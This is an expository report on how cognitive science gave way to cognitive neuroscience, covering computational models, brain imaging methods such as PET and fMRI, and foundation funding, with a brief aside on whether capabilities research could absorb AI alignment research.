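# The shift from cognitive science to cognitive neuroscience, and what it suggests for AI alignment

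## What was cognitive science, and what would it mean for another field to absorb it?

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, artificial intelligence (AI), linguistics, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience. It took shape in the 1950s, mostly in the United States, around the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. Cognitive neuroscience is the newer study of how brain activity produces perception, memory, language and other mental abilities. From the late 1980s, brain imaging and research money drew many psychologists into studying the brain, and some observers say that cognitive neuroscience has since absorbed cognitive science. Whether they are right depends on what cognitive science was and what "absorbed" means.

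### Six disciplines and one idea

In the first half of the twentieth century, most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviourists. They held that psychology could be a science only if it studied behaviour, which can be observed and measured, and they left memories, plans and expectations out of their theories. George Miller, who trained at Harvard in the 1940s, learned to write as a behaviourist but had stopped by the mid-1950s. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, during a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a computer program that proved theorems in logic, the linguist Noam Chomsky presented a formal grammar, and Miller spoke about the narrow limits of short-term memory. A group from IBM also reported using the largest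 computer then available to test a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. Research on the brain was therefore part of cognitive science at the start, though it soon became marginal.

Two decades later, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder, was considering funding AI. Miller argued that AI was only one part of a movement that took in at least six disciplines. He counted psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience as peripheral. The field's best-known diagram comes from a 1978 report, which drew the six as the corners of a hexagon and connected two corners wherever researchers already worked across both disciplines. Eleven of the fifteen possible pairs were connected. The committee behind the report met once, in Kansas City, and by Miller's account each expert knew his own field plus two or three interesting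 findings from the others. After some hours, he recalled, nobody was willing to judge anybody else's subject. In 2003 Miller still preferred the plural, "cognitive sciences".

Not everyone had put neuroscience at the edge of cognitive science. Dellantonio and Pastore recall in *What future for cognitive science(s)?* that in 1973 H. C. Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had moved into AI, sorted the cognitive sciences under four headings, including the physiology of the senses and the brain.

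An argument about computers, reconstructed in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015), tied the central disciplines together. A computer can play chess, and nobody thinks it unscientific to explain its moves by its internal states. Chess takes intelligence in people, so explaining a person's moves by internal states should be equally scientific. In a computer, those states are representations (symbols that stand for something), and the steps between them are computations. Cognitive scientists proposed that the same is true of the mind, and many went further and identified thinking with computation over symbols.

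### A model that adds

This work typically produced computational models, which are theories of mental processes stated exactly enough to run as programs or be solved as equations. One common type is the production system, which Abrahamsen and Bechtel credit to Newell and Simon in *History and core themes*. It has a working memory, which holds the information the model is currently using, and a set of if-then rules that act on that information. An interpreter finds a rule whose "if" part matches the contents of working memory, carries out the "then" part, and repeats the process.

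Four rules are enough for a sum such as 24 + 38. The first comes almost unchanged from the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial*. ACT-R is a production system that the psychologist John Anderson developed. The other three rules follow the pattern of the first.

- Add: if the goal is to add the digits *d1* and *d2* in a column, and *d1* + *d2* = *d3*, then set a subgoal to write *d3* in that column.
- Carry: if the subgoal is to write a number of ten or more, then take ten off it and leave a note of 1 in the next column to the left.
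- Use the note: if the subgoal is to write a number in a column that holds a note, then add 1 to the number and delete the note.
- Write: if the subgoal is to write a number below ten in a column without a note, then write it and make the next column to the left the new goal.

The model starts with the goal of adding the units column, and runs like this:

1. Add applies. Long-term memory supplies 4 + 8 = 12, and the subgoal becomes to write 12.
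2. Carry applies. The subgoal becomes to write 2, and a note of 1 goes into the tens column.
3. Write applies. The model writes 2 and turns to the tens.
4. Add applies again: 2 + 3 = 5, so the subgoal is to write 5.
5. Use the note applies. The 5 becomes 6 and the note disappears.
6. Write applies. The model writes 6, no column remains, and the answer is 62.

Nobody laid down this order in advance. Each step happens because the previous one left something in working memory that a rule could match.

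Such a model makes predictions that can be wrong. It takes four steps to add 24 + 35, which involves no carrying, and six to add 24 + 38, so if people add as the model does, the second sum should take them about 50% longer. If the Carry rule fails to leave its note, the model answers 52, as a child who forgets to carry would. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that programs in general are theories that predict which problems a person will solve and how long each will take, "up to a proportionality constant", meaning that the duration of a step still has to be measured. Newell and Simon later asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, and built some of the strategies they heard into their programs.

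### Software without hardware

None of the four rules mentions nerve cells. Many cognitive scientists left them out on principle, and philosophers defended this choice with the autonomy thesis, the view that mental processes can be explained without knowing how the brain carries them out.

The defence relies on the fact that the same computer can run a word processor in the morning and a chess program in the afternoon. The hardware stays the same, so the program must explain the difference. If the brain is also a general-purpose computer, a psychologist can work out which programs it runs without studying its wiring. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam put it, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". The adding model would be the same theory of addition whether it ran on silicon or on neurons.

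Believers in autonomy accepted that the brain does the thinking, but they claimed that facts about the brain place few constraints on a theory of the program. Their argument depended on the premise that the brain resembles a general-purpose computer. A pocket calculator, by contrast, has its one job built into its circuits, so its wiring explains a great deal. Boone and Piccinini point out that some philosophers dropped the general-purpose premise but still believed in autonomy, arguing that explaining what a mental capacity does is a different task from describing the structures that carry it out.

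David Marr, a British vision scientist, gave this division of labour its standard vocabulary in his 1982 book *Vision*, which distinguished three levels of analysis. *Introduction to The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Neuroscience* (Ochsner and Kosslyn, 2013) summarises them. The computational level describes what problem a system solves. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

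Addition shows the difference. At the computational level, the task is to get from 24 and 38 to 62, by whatever route. At the algorithmic level there are several routes. The four rules above are one, and counting upwards from 38 is another, slower one. At the implementation level the machinery might be pencil marks, the gears of an old adding machine, transistors or neurons. (The names mislead a little, since the steps of a computation belong to the algorithmic level.)

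On the traditional view that Boone and Piccinini describe, psychologists studied the top two levels, with help from computer scientists, linguists, anthropologists and philosophers, and left the implementation level to neuroscientists. Neuroscientists could say what the mind is made of, but not what it does or how, so a psychologist who wanted to know how people add had no pressing reason to ask one. On this view, they write, "cognitive neuroscience" is "almost an oxymoron".

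Practice largely fitted the theory. According to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, cognitive scientists of the late 1970s followed neuroscience but made no major attempt to connect their work with it. In the 1977 first volume of the journal *Cognitive Science*, eight articles came from authors in computer science, six from authors in psychology, one from both, and none from a neuroscience department.

Marr's work can be cited both for and against this arrangement, though. Boone and Piccinini list *Vision* among the landmark works that contain something like the old two-part picture. Ochsner and Kosslyn read the same book as a foundation of cognitive neuroscience, because Marr insisted that nobody can understand vision without connecting all three levels. Both readings have some support. Marr separated the levels clearly enough for people to specialise in one, but he also thought that a specialist in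 one would not fully solve the problem.

### A name from a taxi

Michael Gazzaniga, a neuroscientist, had made his name studying split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the late 1970s he was at Cornell's medical school in New York, and he and Miller began to trade stories, his from the clinic and Miller's from the laboratory. In the autobiographical essay *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, he describes taking Miller on hospital rounds. One patient, an executive who had fallen down a staircase, answered "Yes, sir" each time a technician asked whether he was comfortable, and the technician concluded that nothing was wrong with him. Gazzaniga then asked whether he was the King of Siam, and the man again answered "Yes, sir." Miller remarked that psychologists have to rush college students to get them to make errors, while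 in the clinic the errors come with little or no effort.

According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *About CNS*, the two men came up with the name "cognitive neuroscience" in the back of a New York taxi. They were on their way to a dinner at the Algonquin Hotel for scientists from Rockefeller and Cornell universities who were joining forces to study how the brain enables the mind. Neither remembers, or will say, who said the name first. Accounts differ on the date. An interviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Interview with a Brain Science Mastermind* puts it in 1980, which is too late, because on 7 February 1979 Gazzaniga (1979) wrote to the president of Rockefeller University about their "joint Cornell/Rockefeller Program in Cognitive Neuroscience".

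The meaning of the name was vaguer at first. Gazzaniga recalls that he and Miller knew mainly that they did not want to go on matching lost abilities to damaged areas of the brain. He is more definite in *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), where he says that in the mid-1970s neuroscience often lacked theory and cognitive science lacked real constraints. A model might reproduce what people do without showing whether the brain did it the same way. Two programs that add by different methods give the same answer, and with some adjustment they may predict similar timings too. The plan was to build a cognitive model and then look for the neural components that correspond to its parts. Gazzaniga's example of an early attempt is Stephen Kosslyn, who had a model of how people form mental images and looked for its modules in the brain.

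On that plan, the psychologist's model comes first, and evidence from the brain is used to check it. This is a partnership that is fairly flattering to cognitive science. It also fits what Miller had wanted all along, a science that would describe the mind's computations and show how the brain carries them out.

### Five signs of absorption

People describe what happened next in terms that mean different things. Within one introduction, Boone and Piccinini write both that cognitive neuroscience is replacing traditional cognitive science and that cognitive psychology and the relevant parts of neuroscience are merging. This report uses "absorption" more strictly, to mean that a neighbouring field comes to supply most of a field's people, money, questions and standards of evidence. One can check for absorption using five signs, each with a baseline in the late 1970s.

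| Sign | What to look at | Cognitive science in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The training and departments of the field's authors | Mostly computer scientists and psychologists |
| Who pays | The main funders, and what they want for their money | Among others, the Sloan Foundation, which wanted the disciplines to talk to one another |
| Which questions people ask | What a typical paper tries to find out | What procedure the mind follows |
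| What counts as evidence | Which results can sink a theory | Response times, errors, thinking aloud, whether the program runs |
| Under what name | Journals, societies, departments, degrees | "Cognitive science", with a journal from 1977 and a society that first met in 1979 |

The name is the easiest sign to check and probably the weakest. Dartmouth College renamed its psychology department Psychological and Brain Sciences, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported, but a new name does not change the work people do there. A journal can also keep its title while its contents change. Questions and evidence matter more, but they are harder to count. If a psychologist moves to a neuroscience department, takes a neuroscience grant and keeps testing models of memory against response times, three of the five signs may have changed, but the science has not changed much.

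In a merger, unlike an absorption, both fields change. If psychologists learn to use scanners and neuroscientists start designing their experiments around computational models, the result is a joint field whose questions neither side would have asked alone. Telling a merger from an absorption requires looking at whether the neuroscientists changed as well as the psychologists, which people who complain of absorption do not always do.

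Growth side by side is a separate case, in which the older field keeps its people, money and methods while its neighbour grows faster. Shares of the total can mislead badly in this case. Suppose a thousand researchers build models of the mind and another thousand study the brain, and the second group grows to ten thousand while the first stays the same size. The modellers have gone from half of the total to an eleventh without losing anyone. They may well feel absorbed, but on this definition they have been absorbed only if the newcomers have also taken over their journals, posts and grants.

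The case interests people who work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Capabilities research, a much larger related field, makes AI systems able to do more, whatever aims they serve. The two fields often share tools, employers and people. Anyone who fears that capabilities research could absorb alignment can check for the same five signs.

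## What did brain imaging offer psychologists?

In the early 1980s, a psychologist who wanted to know whether people really carry a 1 when they add 24 and 38 could time their answers and count their mistakes. Both measurements are cheap, and a timer can be accurate to a few thousandths of a second. But they record only when a person answered and whether the answer was right, so the psychologist has to infer how the person got there.

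Patients with brain damage provided another source of evidence. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* (Price, 2012) describes some who can no longer read words with odd spellings, such as "yacht", and others who can no longer read invented words, such as "yatched". A single reading procedure would be unlikely to fail in these two opposite ways, so researchers inferred that there are at least two routes from print to speech. Presumably readers recognise the whole word on one route and build up the sound from the letters on the other.

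One patient, known for decades only as H.M., influenced theories of memory more than most experiments did. After surgeons removed the tips of his temporal lobes to stop severe epileptic seizures, he could not form memories of new events, though he could still hold information for about two minutes. According to Ochsner and Kosslyn, many psychologists and neuroscientists spent much of the next 20 to 30 years revising their theories to account for his case and similar later findings.

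Researchers cannot control which regions a stroke damages, though. It often damages several, and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards, so a patient's lost abilities are an uncertain guide to what the damaged regions used to do. Neurologists had long treated Broca's area, part of the left frontal lobe, as the place that produces speech. But Price notes that damage confined to it causes only temporary trouble with speaking, and that lasting trouble follows when the damage extends further. Imaging offered the prospect of observing the same regions at work in healthy people.

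### Subtraction

The logic of the first imaging experiments dates from the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders worked out how to time a mental step. Radboud University's *Biography F.C. Donders* describes how he and his student De Jaager gave people simple tasks with lights and buttons. Three tasks of this sort, with invented times, show the idea:

- Press the button when the light comes on: 220 milliseconds.
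- The light may be red or green, and you press only for red: 270 milliseconds.
- Press the left button for red and the right button for green: 310 milliseconds.

All three tasks involve seeing a light and pressing a button. The second adds telling red from green, so that step takes 270 − 220 = 50 milliseconds, close to Donders's own figure for colour. The third adds a choice between buttons, which takes another 40 milliseconds. Both times come from subtraction rather than direct measurement. Similarly, if people take longer to add 24 + 38 than 24 + 35, the difference is an estimate of the time it takes to carry.

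Subtraction works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, which psychologists call the assumption of pure insertion. Suppose people waiting for red also hold their finger back a little, and so press more slowly once they have decided. Then some of the 50 milliseconds comes from slower pressing, and the total doesn't show how much.

### Radioactive water

Physiologists had suspected since the nineteenth century that mental work increases blood flow to particular parts of the brain. Marcus Raichle's *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* describes a case that John Fulton, then training as a neurosurgeon in Boston, reported in 1928. The patient had malformed blood vessels over the visual part of the brain, and a failed operation to remove them had left a gap in the skull. The patient heard a noise in their head during any visual task. Fulton recorded the noise through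 the gap and found that it increased only slightly when the patient opened both eyes but greatly when the patient read.

Positron emission tomography (PET) made this sort of observation possible without opening the skull. A technician injects the volunteer with water containing radioactive oxygen. The blood carries the water to the brain, and busier regions receive more of it because they draw more blood. Each decaying atom emits a positron, which soon meets an electron, and the pair turns into two gamma rays that travel in opposite directions. Detectors around the head register the rays, and a computer works out where they came from to produce a map of blood flow.

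Raichle, a neurologist and radiologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped develop the method there. According to the university's *Mysteries explored*, its engineers and scientists built the first modern PET scanner in 1975. Raichle explains that researchers came to prefer measuring blood flow over metabolism because it was quick. A scan takes less than a minute, and the tracer loses half its radioactivity every 123 seconds. Only about 3% is left ten minutes after an injection, so researchers can then give the same person a fresh dose and scan them during a different task.

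A PET scan adds up everything that happens in the brain over about 40 seconds, during which a person might read 40 words, so it cannot time the steps that Donders timed. PET is also indirect. In 1955 William Landau, who worked on the animal technique from which PET descends, compared that technique to finding out what a factory does by measuring "the intake of water and the output of sewage".

### Words in the scanner

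A single PET image shows very little about any particular task, because the brain is always active. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, says that the brain accounts for about 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its energy use, and that a task often raises the brain's consumption by less than 5%. Donders' method offered a way to isolate this small change by scanning people during two tasks that differ in one mental step and subtracting one image from the other.

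In 1988 Steven Petersen, Peter Fox, Michael Posner, Mark Mintun and Raichle did this with single words. Volunteers saw or heard nouns one at a time and either did nothing, repeated the noun, or said a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "cake". As in Donders' experiments, each task contained the one before it plus something new, so the team subtracted the brain activity measured in each task from that in the next. Price lists the regions they reported.

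| Task | Task to subtract | What should be left | Where the team placed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See or hear a noun | Look at a small mark on a screen | Taking in the word | Seen words: visual areas at the back of the left hemisphere. Heard words: where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet |
| Repeat the noun | See or hear the noun | Planning and making speech | Planning: left premotor cortex, left insula and supplementary motor area. Making: the cortex that controls movement |
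| Say a verb for the noun | Repeat the noun | Using the meaning and finding a word | Meaning: lower part of the left frontal lobe. Finding the word: upper side of the frontal lobe. Selecting a response: anterior cingulate, on the brain's inner surface |

In both of the last two tasks, the volunteer sees a word and says one. Subtracting one task's image from the other's should cancel the activity of seeing and speaking, and leave the activity needed to come up with "eat" on seeing "cake".

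Subtracting the activity for repeating words from the activity for finding verbs left several regions, but did not show which mental operation each one carried out. The team assigned the operations in the last column of the table partly through what Price calls "other deductions", meaning reasoning from what they already knew about words. A decade later, in *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory*, Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond were still reviewing attempts to identify which mental operations the lower left frontal region carries out.

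On the older neurological account that Price summarises, written words are recognised in one area of the left hemisphere, heard words in another, and speech comes from Broca's area. From the experiment, Petersen and his colleagues proposed a small number of separate areas, connected by parallel routes between the sight, sound, pronunciation and meaning of words. Psychologists who had inferred two reading routes from "yacht" and "yatched" already had a similar idea, and the experiment added a location in the brain for each part.

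*Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, by Petersen, Fox and colleagues, gave a longer account the following year. The group then tested one of the locations it had mapped. If the visual area in the left hemisphere handles the form of written words, it should respond to real words and to invented ones that follow English spelling, but not to random strings of letters or to shapes that merely look like letters. Price reports that the area responded this way. This is a stronger result than the original map because the test could have contradicted the group's prediction.

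The early studies also found activity in the right cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain, that seemed to go with the thinking in the task and not with the seeing or speaking. The group then showed in a patient study that damage to the right cerebellum impairs learning through practice and the detection of errors. Imaging had suggested where to look, and the patient study provided evidence that the region was doing something necessary.

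Researchers raised objections from the beginning. The team averaged its images across people because a difference this small is hard to see in one person's scan. Price cites researchers who argued against averaging because surgeons, stimulating patients' brains during operations, had found language in different places in different people. A later section discusses whether any such image can support conclusions about mental processes. *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain*, published in Science in 1988, opens with the claim that the brain "localizes mental operations of the kind posited by cognitive theories".

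On this view, cognitive theories supply the list of mental operations, and brain imaging shows where in the brain each one happens. But imaging also changes what counts as evidence, because a difference in blood flow can now support or undermine a claim about the mind.

### What a stopwatch would miss

Imaging could show that practice changes which parts of the brain people use for a task. When volunteers first find verbs for a list of nouns, certain regions are active that are quiet when they only read the nouns. Raichle reports that after they have practised the same list, those regions go quiet and others take over. A psychologist timing the task could see that people got faster, but not that they were now using different parts of the brain, perhaps because they were remembering their earlier answers instead of searching for new ones.

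Raichle also thought that imaging resolved the old worry about pure insertion. Reaction times can't show whether adding a step to a task has changed the other steps. Images can reveal a change, because a region that was active in the simpler task may go quiet in the harder one, as happened with the verb task. He is right that a scanner can detect the problem, at least when the change is big enough to alter blood flow, but detecting it does not repair the subtraction. If reading aloud and finding a verb use the speech regions differently, the difference between the two images reflects more than finding a verb.

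### From blood to brightness

PET was hard for laboratories to adopt. As *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* describes, it needs a cyclotron (a particle accelerator that makes the radioactive atoms), specialised staff to run it, and a fresh supply of tracer every day. The radioactive water used as a tracer loses half its radioactivity in two minutes, so the cyclotron has to be close to the scanner. The radiation also limits how often each person can take part.

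Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) removed most of these obstacles. Hospitals already used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to take detailed pictures of anatomy. The functional version takes pictures of the same brain every few seconds and looks for small changes in brightness. The chain from thought to brightness has five links:

1. Neurons in a region become more active and use slightly more oxygen.
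2. After a second or more, the local blood vessels deliver more blood, and the flow rises by much more than the use of oxygen.
3. The blood leaving the region therefore has more oxygen in it than before, and less of its haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) is empty.
4. Haemoglobin without oxygen is weakly magnetic and distorts the magnetic field around it. With less of it, the field becomes more even.
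5. The scanner's magnet lines up the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue's water, a pulse of radio waves disturbs them, and they send back a faint radio signal that fades. In a more even field it fades more slowly, so that part of the picture is brighter.

Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent". The method works because blood flow to an active region rises by more than the region's oxygen use. In PET studies in 1986 and 1988, Fox, Raichle and their colleagues had found that stimulating touch or sight raised blood flow a lot but oxygen use hardly at all, which contradicted what most physiologists believed. Suppose, for illustration, that a region receives 100 units of oxygen a second and uses 40, so that the blood leaves it 60% full. During a task, the flow rises by 30% and oxygen use by 5%. Now 130 units arrive and the region uses 42, so the remaining 88 units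 leave the blood about 68% full, even though the region is using more oxygen than before.

In 1990 Seiji Ogawa, the inventor of functional MRI, and his colleagues scanned rodents in a strong 7-tesla magnet while changing the proportion of oxygen in the air the animals breathed. As the oxygen fell, the blood vessels showed up in the image. *Clustering Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Time Series in Glioblastoma Characterization* reports that the team checked the effect with test tubes of blood, with and without oxygen. So MRI could detect the oxygen in blood. According to *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?*, Ogawa's team wrongly speculated that an active region would use up oxygen and look darker.

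Experiments on human volunteers showed that active brain regions were brighter in BOLD images. In 1991 John Belliveau had shown the first functional MRI images of people, using an injected contrast agent. That same year, groups in Massachusetts and Minnesota independently detected the BOLD signal in people without an injection, within months of each other, and they published in 1992. When Kenneth Kwong and colleagues flashed light at volunteers, the signal from the visual cortex rose by about 2%, according to *Functional MRI in Radiology*. Ogawa's group also found a rise in the visual cortex, and Peter Bandettini's group found one in the motor cortex when volunteers moved.

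Blood flow begins to rise one to three seconds after neural activity does, and the signal from a brief event typically peaks at around five seconds. Donders' colour judgement took a twentieth of a second, about a hundredth of that time. The method is much more precise about location, and *Neuroimaging in cluster headache and other trigeminal autonomic cephalalgias* puts the signal "within millimeters" of the activity. A psychologist who switches from reaction times to fMRI therefore gives up precise timing for fairly precise information about location.

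### How fast it spread

Because fMRI used no tracer, it exposed participants to no radiation. Price points out that researchers could now scan children, and women of childbearing age, whom PET studies had left out. They could also answer the complaint about averaging by scanning one person many times, collecting enough data to analyze that person alone, and studying how individuals differ.

The first fMRI studies of language mostly repeated PET experiments. With both methods, finding words activated the lower frontal lobe and the insula more than repeating them did, and playing speech faster raised activity in the upper temporal lobes in proportion. Price reasonably finds this agreement reassuring, because the two methods measure different properties of the blood and could have given different results. She dates PET's heyday to 1992–1996 and fMRI's takeover to 1997–2001.

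Her own review shows how much the field had grown. She set out to cover studies of language in healthy adults between 1992 and 2011, but left out studies of patients, studies of differences between people, and studies that inferred mental processes from brain activity, citing limited time and the more than a thousand papers to consider. Language was one of many topics in imaging research. Ochsner and Kosslyn call functional imaging "in many ways the single most important contributor" to the rise of cognitive neuroscience.

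Convenience only partly explains the rise of brain imaging. Researchers who recorded electrical activity from the scalp already had a cheaper method that could follow the brain through fractions of a second, and they had been using it to study human thought for longer. *Under the Mind's Hood*, a history of such research, says imaging overtook scalp recording because pictures of active brain areas appeal to people more than voltage traces do, and because the imagers recruited experimental psychologists.

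### A contrast, worked through

An fMRI image of a "brain area for" something comes from a comparison between tasks, which researchers call a contrast. In an invented example, a researcher measures the signal at one spot in the left frontal lobe of six volunteers. Each volunteer spends a few minutes reading nouns aloud and a few minutes thinking of verbs that go with nouns. The researcher then averages the signal for each task, in arbitrary units.

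| Volunteer | Reading nouns | Finding verbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,004 | 1,010 | 6 |
| 3 | 996 | 1,011 | 15 |
| 4 | 1,008 | 1,011 | 3 |
| 5 | 992 | 1,001 | 9 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 9 |

The average difference is 9, or 0.9% of the signal. Whether that is impressive depends on how much the differences vary from person to person. Their standard deviation is 4.24. Dividing it by the square root of the number of volunteers gives the standard error, 4.24 ÷ 2.45 = 1.73, which is the typical error one would expect in the average. The test statistic, *t*, is the average difference divided by the standard error:

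*t* = 9 ÷ 1.73 = 5.2

If the two tasks had the same effect on this spot, chance would produce a *t* at least this far from zero about 3 or 4 times in a thousand. That would be good evidence of a difference if researchers tested only one spot. But they test every spot in the brain, and if there are 50,000 of them, about 175 would reach 5.2 in either direction by chance even if the tasks had the same effect everywhere. Researchers therefore set a much stricter threshold and colour in only the spots that pass it.

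The coloured patch on the finished image is a map of *t* values. It shows where the signal differed reliably between finding verbs and reading nouns, but not why.

### Why the imagers needed psychologists

The raw figure of 1,000 in the table is meaningful only in comparison, so the result depends on which two tasks the researcher chooses. If the researcher had compared finding verbs with lying still, the contrast would have included seeing, reading, speaking and paying attention, and the spot in the frontal lobe would have been one of dozens.

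Cognitive psychologists had spent decades on this problem with reaction times. Their rule, as Raichle describes it in his 2015 essay, was that the control task must contain every element of the main task except the one under study. He calls the careful choice of tasks a major contribution of cognitive psychology to the new field. Boone and Piccinini count the use of cognitive psychologists' experimental procedures among the three features that best illustrate cognitive neuroscience.

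There is some historical evidence that the tasks mattered as much as the machines. From the early 1960s, David Ingvar, Niels Lassen and their Scandinavian colleagues measured blood flow in regions of the living human brain, using radiation detectors arranged around the head like a helmet. They showed that the flow changed when people did things. Most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists ignored the method through the 1970s. Interest grew rapidly in the 1980s, when cognitive psychologists joined in. Raichle suggests that combining cognitive science, neuroscience and imaging "may well" have made the difference. His caution is right, because PET arrived at about the same time and gave much better pictures than the helmet.

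Posner, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and Raichle were the public faces of the partnership. They organised a colloquium on imaging for the National Academy of Sciences in 1997, and *The neuroimaging of human brain function* (Posner and Raichle, 1998) introduced its papers. Most of the equipment in those years came from medicine, but most of the questions came from psychology. Judged by who set the questions, cognitive science had not yet lost ground to neuroscience.

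But one of the neuroscientists' best-known discoveries came from breaking the psychologists' rule. Raichle's laboratory kept scanning people at rest, a habit left over from simpler experiments on the senses, although rest is a poor control for almost any task. At some point he began subtracting the task images from the resting ones, instead of the reverse. Whatever the task, some of the same regions near the middle of the brain had been more active at rest. He kept examples in a folder labelled MMPA, for "mystery medial parietal area".

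His colleague Gordon Shulman then pooled nine PET studies with 134 volunteers and found a network of brain regions that became less active during demanding tasks. It is now called the default mode network, and laboratories worldwide study it. No theory in cognitive psychology had predicted it, and a psychologist who always used a proper control task would never have seen it.

### An hour in the scanner

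An MRI experiment needs a scanner, trained operators and someone to analyse the images, whereas a reaction-time experiment needs only a quiet room, a computer and a volunteer. *Under the Mind's Hood* calls the MRI methods "more affordable", but it is comparing them with PET, which needs a cyclotron.

Universities commonly charge researchers by the hour for scanner time. At invented prices of $500 an hour for the scanner and $20 an hour for each volunteer, testing twenty volunteers for an hour each would cost $400 in a quiet room with a timer and $10,400 in the scanner. The larger sum would pay for testing 520 people with the timer. Few psychology departments could pay for many scanning studies out of their own budgets, so a psychologist who wanted to scan needed a grant or a colleague who had one.

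## Who paid for cognitive neuroscience, and how much?

The federal government provided most of the money for brain research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for most other sciences. Private foundations spent far less, but they started earlier and funded cognitive science and cognitive neuroscience by name. The main sums below are also given in 2024 dollars, using the US consumer price index, by which a 1980 dollar is worth about $3.80 and a 1992 dollar about $2.24.

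### The Sloan Foundation's bridge

By Miller's account, the Sloan Foundation had just finished a successful programme of support for neuroscience in 1976. Two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, thought the next step was to bridge the gap between brain and mind, and they chose the name "cognitive science" for it.

Miller's case for funding six disciplines instead of AI alone was partly about money. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that a grant for AI would be spent on computers. The foundation was also sensitive to the charge that it had become part of the endowment of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so a broader programme suited it. The foundation's plan had centred on the brain before Miller put the brain at the edge of his, so it is a bit odd to describe the brain's later return as something neuroscientists imposed from outside.

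The Sloan Foundation gave universities grants on condition that they use them to promote communication between disciplines, and seminars and symposia flourished for several years. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) used its grant for a 1979 conference in La Jolla, which, according to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, the organisers announced as the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. One of the programme's smaller grants went to Gazzaniga at Cornell, and Miller credits it with starting cognitive neuroscience.

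Miller gives no total for the programme, but the foundation's overall giving sets a rough ceiling. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reports that the whole foundation gave $20 million a year when Ralph Gomory took charge of it at the end of the 1980s, and that had to cover about 100 fellowships for young scientists and much else. Cognitive science probably never received more than a few million dollars a year. The foundation then moved on, which Miller regretted.

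### Twelve million dollars

The next patron, the James S. McDonnell Foundation, wanted the study of the mind to include the brain from the start. The aerospace manufacturer James McDonnell had launched it in 1950 with $500,000, and for three decades, as Rubin recounts in *McDonnell*, it gave mostly to schools, hospitals and charities in its home city of St. Louis. In 1980 it gave $5.5 million (about $21 million in 2024 dollars) to Washington University, where Raichle worked on PET, for a centre to study higher brain function. WashU's *Empowering a community* lists a further $5 million in 1983 for a centre on the brain's cells and molecules.

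John Bruer became the foundation's president in 1986. As a philosophy student at Rockefeller University, he had learned to admire cognitive psychology from Miller's research group. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*, Bruer recalls that his board approved first steps towards a cognitive neuroscience programme and that he turned to Miller to help organise it. Miller chaired a planning meeting that included Gazzaniga, Posner, Raichle and Steve Hillyard, who studied attention by recording electrical activity from the scalp. They advised the foundation to fund a summer school and five panels in which neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists would work out what research deserved support. The panels were divided by mental function, rather than by brain region, into memory, emotion, higher cognitive skills, action and attention.

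Eighteen months later the programme had its guidelines and a second funder, the Pew Charitable Trusts of Philadelphia. Miller ran it from Princeton. Not everyone around him was convinced it would work. The psychologist William Hirst remembers wondering aloud, in a bar with Miller and Gazzaniga, whether anybody would learn anything meaningful from pictures of the brain. Miller wasn't sure either, but he thought it would be wrong to give up before trying hard.

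The two foundations put up $12 million for the first three years, or about $30 million in 2024 dollars. Most of it seems to have gone to a few universities. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported a plan to give six institutions $1.2 million each in December 1989, and named thirteen competitors. The foundations ended up choosing more than six. The Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* describes the $1.2 million grant to a consortium in La Jolla and says that similar grants went to Arizona, Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins, McGill's Montreal Neurological Institute, Oregon, Oxford and MIT. Brown, Harvard, Iowa, Pittsburgh and Yale competed but are not on the list. If all eight grants were the same size, they came to $9.6 million, four-fifths of the $12 million.

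In La Jolla the money supported eight graduate students and four postdoctoral researchers at a centre run jointly by UCSD, the Salk Institute and the Scripps Clinic. Its director, Terrence Sejnowski, headed a computational neurobiology laboratory and had helped to develop neural network models of the mind, so a modeller ran at least one of the centres. The grant works out at $400,000 a year if it lasted three years, as the newspaper reported, or $300,000 if it lasted four, as in the James S. McDonnell Foundation's own record. Either amount is enough for a university to train a dozen people, but not to buy and staff a PET scanner and a cyclotron.

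The smaller grants also paid for people more than machines. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* describes non-renewable research grants of $30,000 a year for two years, with a preference for work that joined at least two parts of the field. The James S. McDonnell Foundation's *Research Grant–McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience* lists $57,916 for John Allman at the California Institute of Technology, close to the $60,000 that such a grant allowed. If scanner time cost $500 an hour, a price invented for illustration, a year's money would buy 60 hours and leave nothing for salaries.

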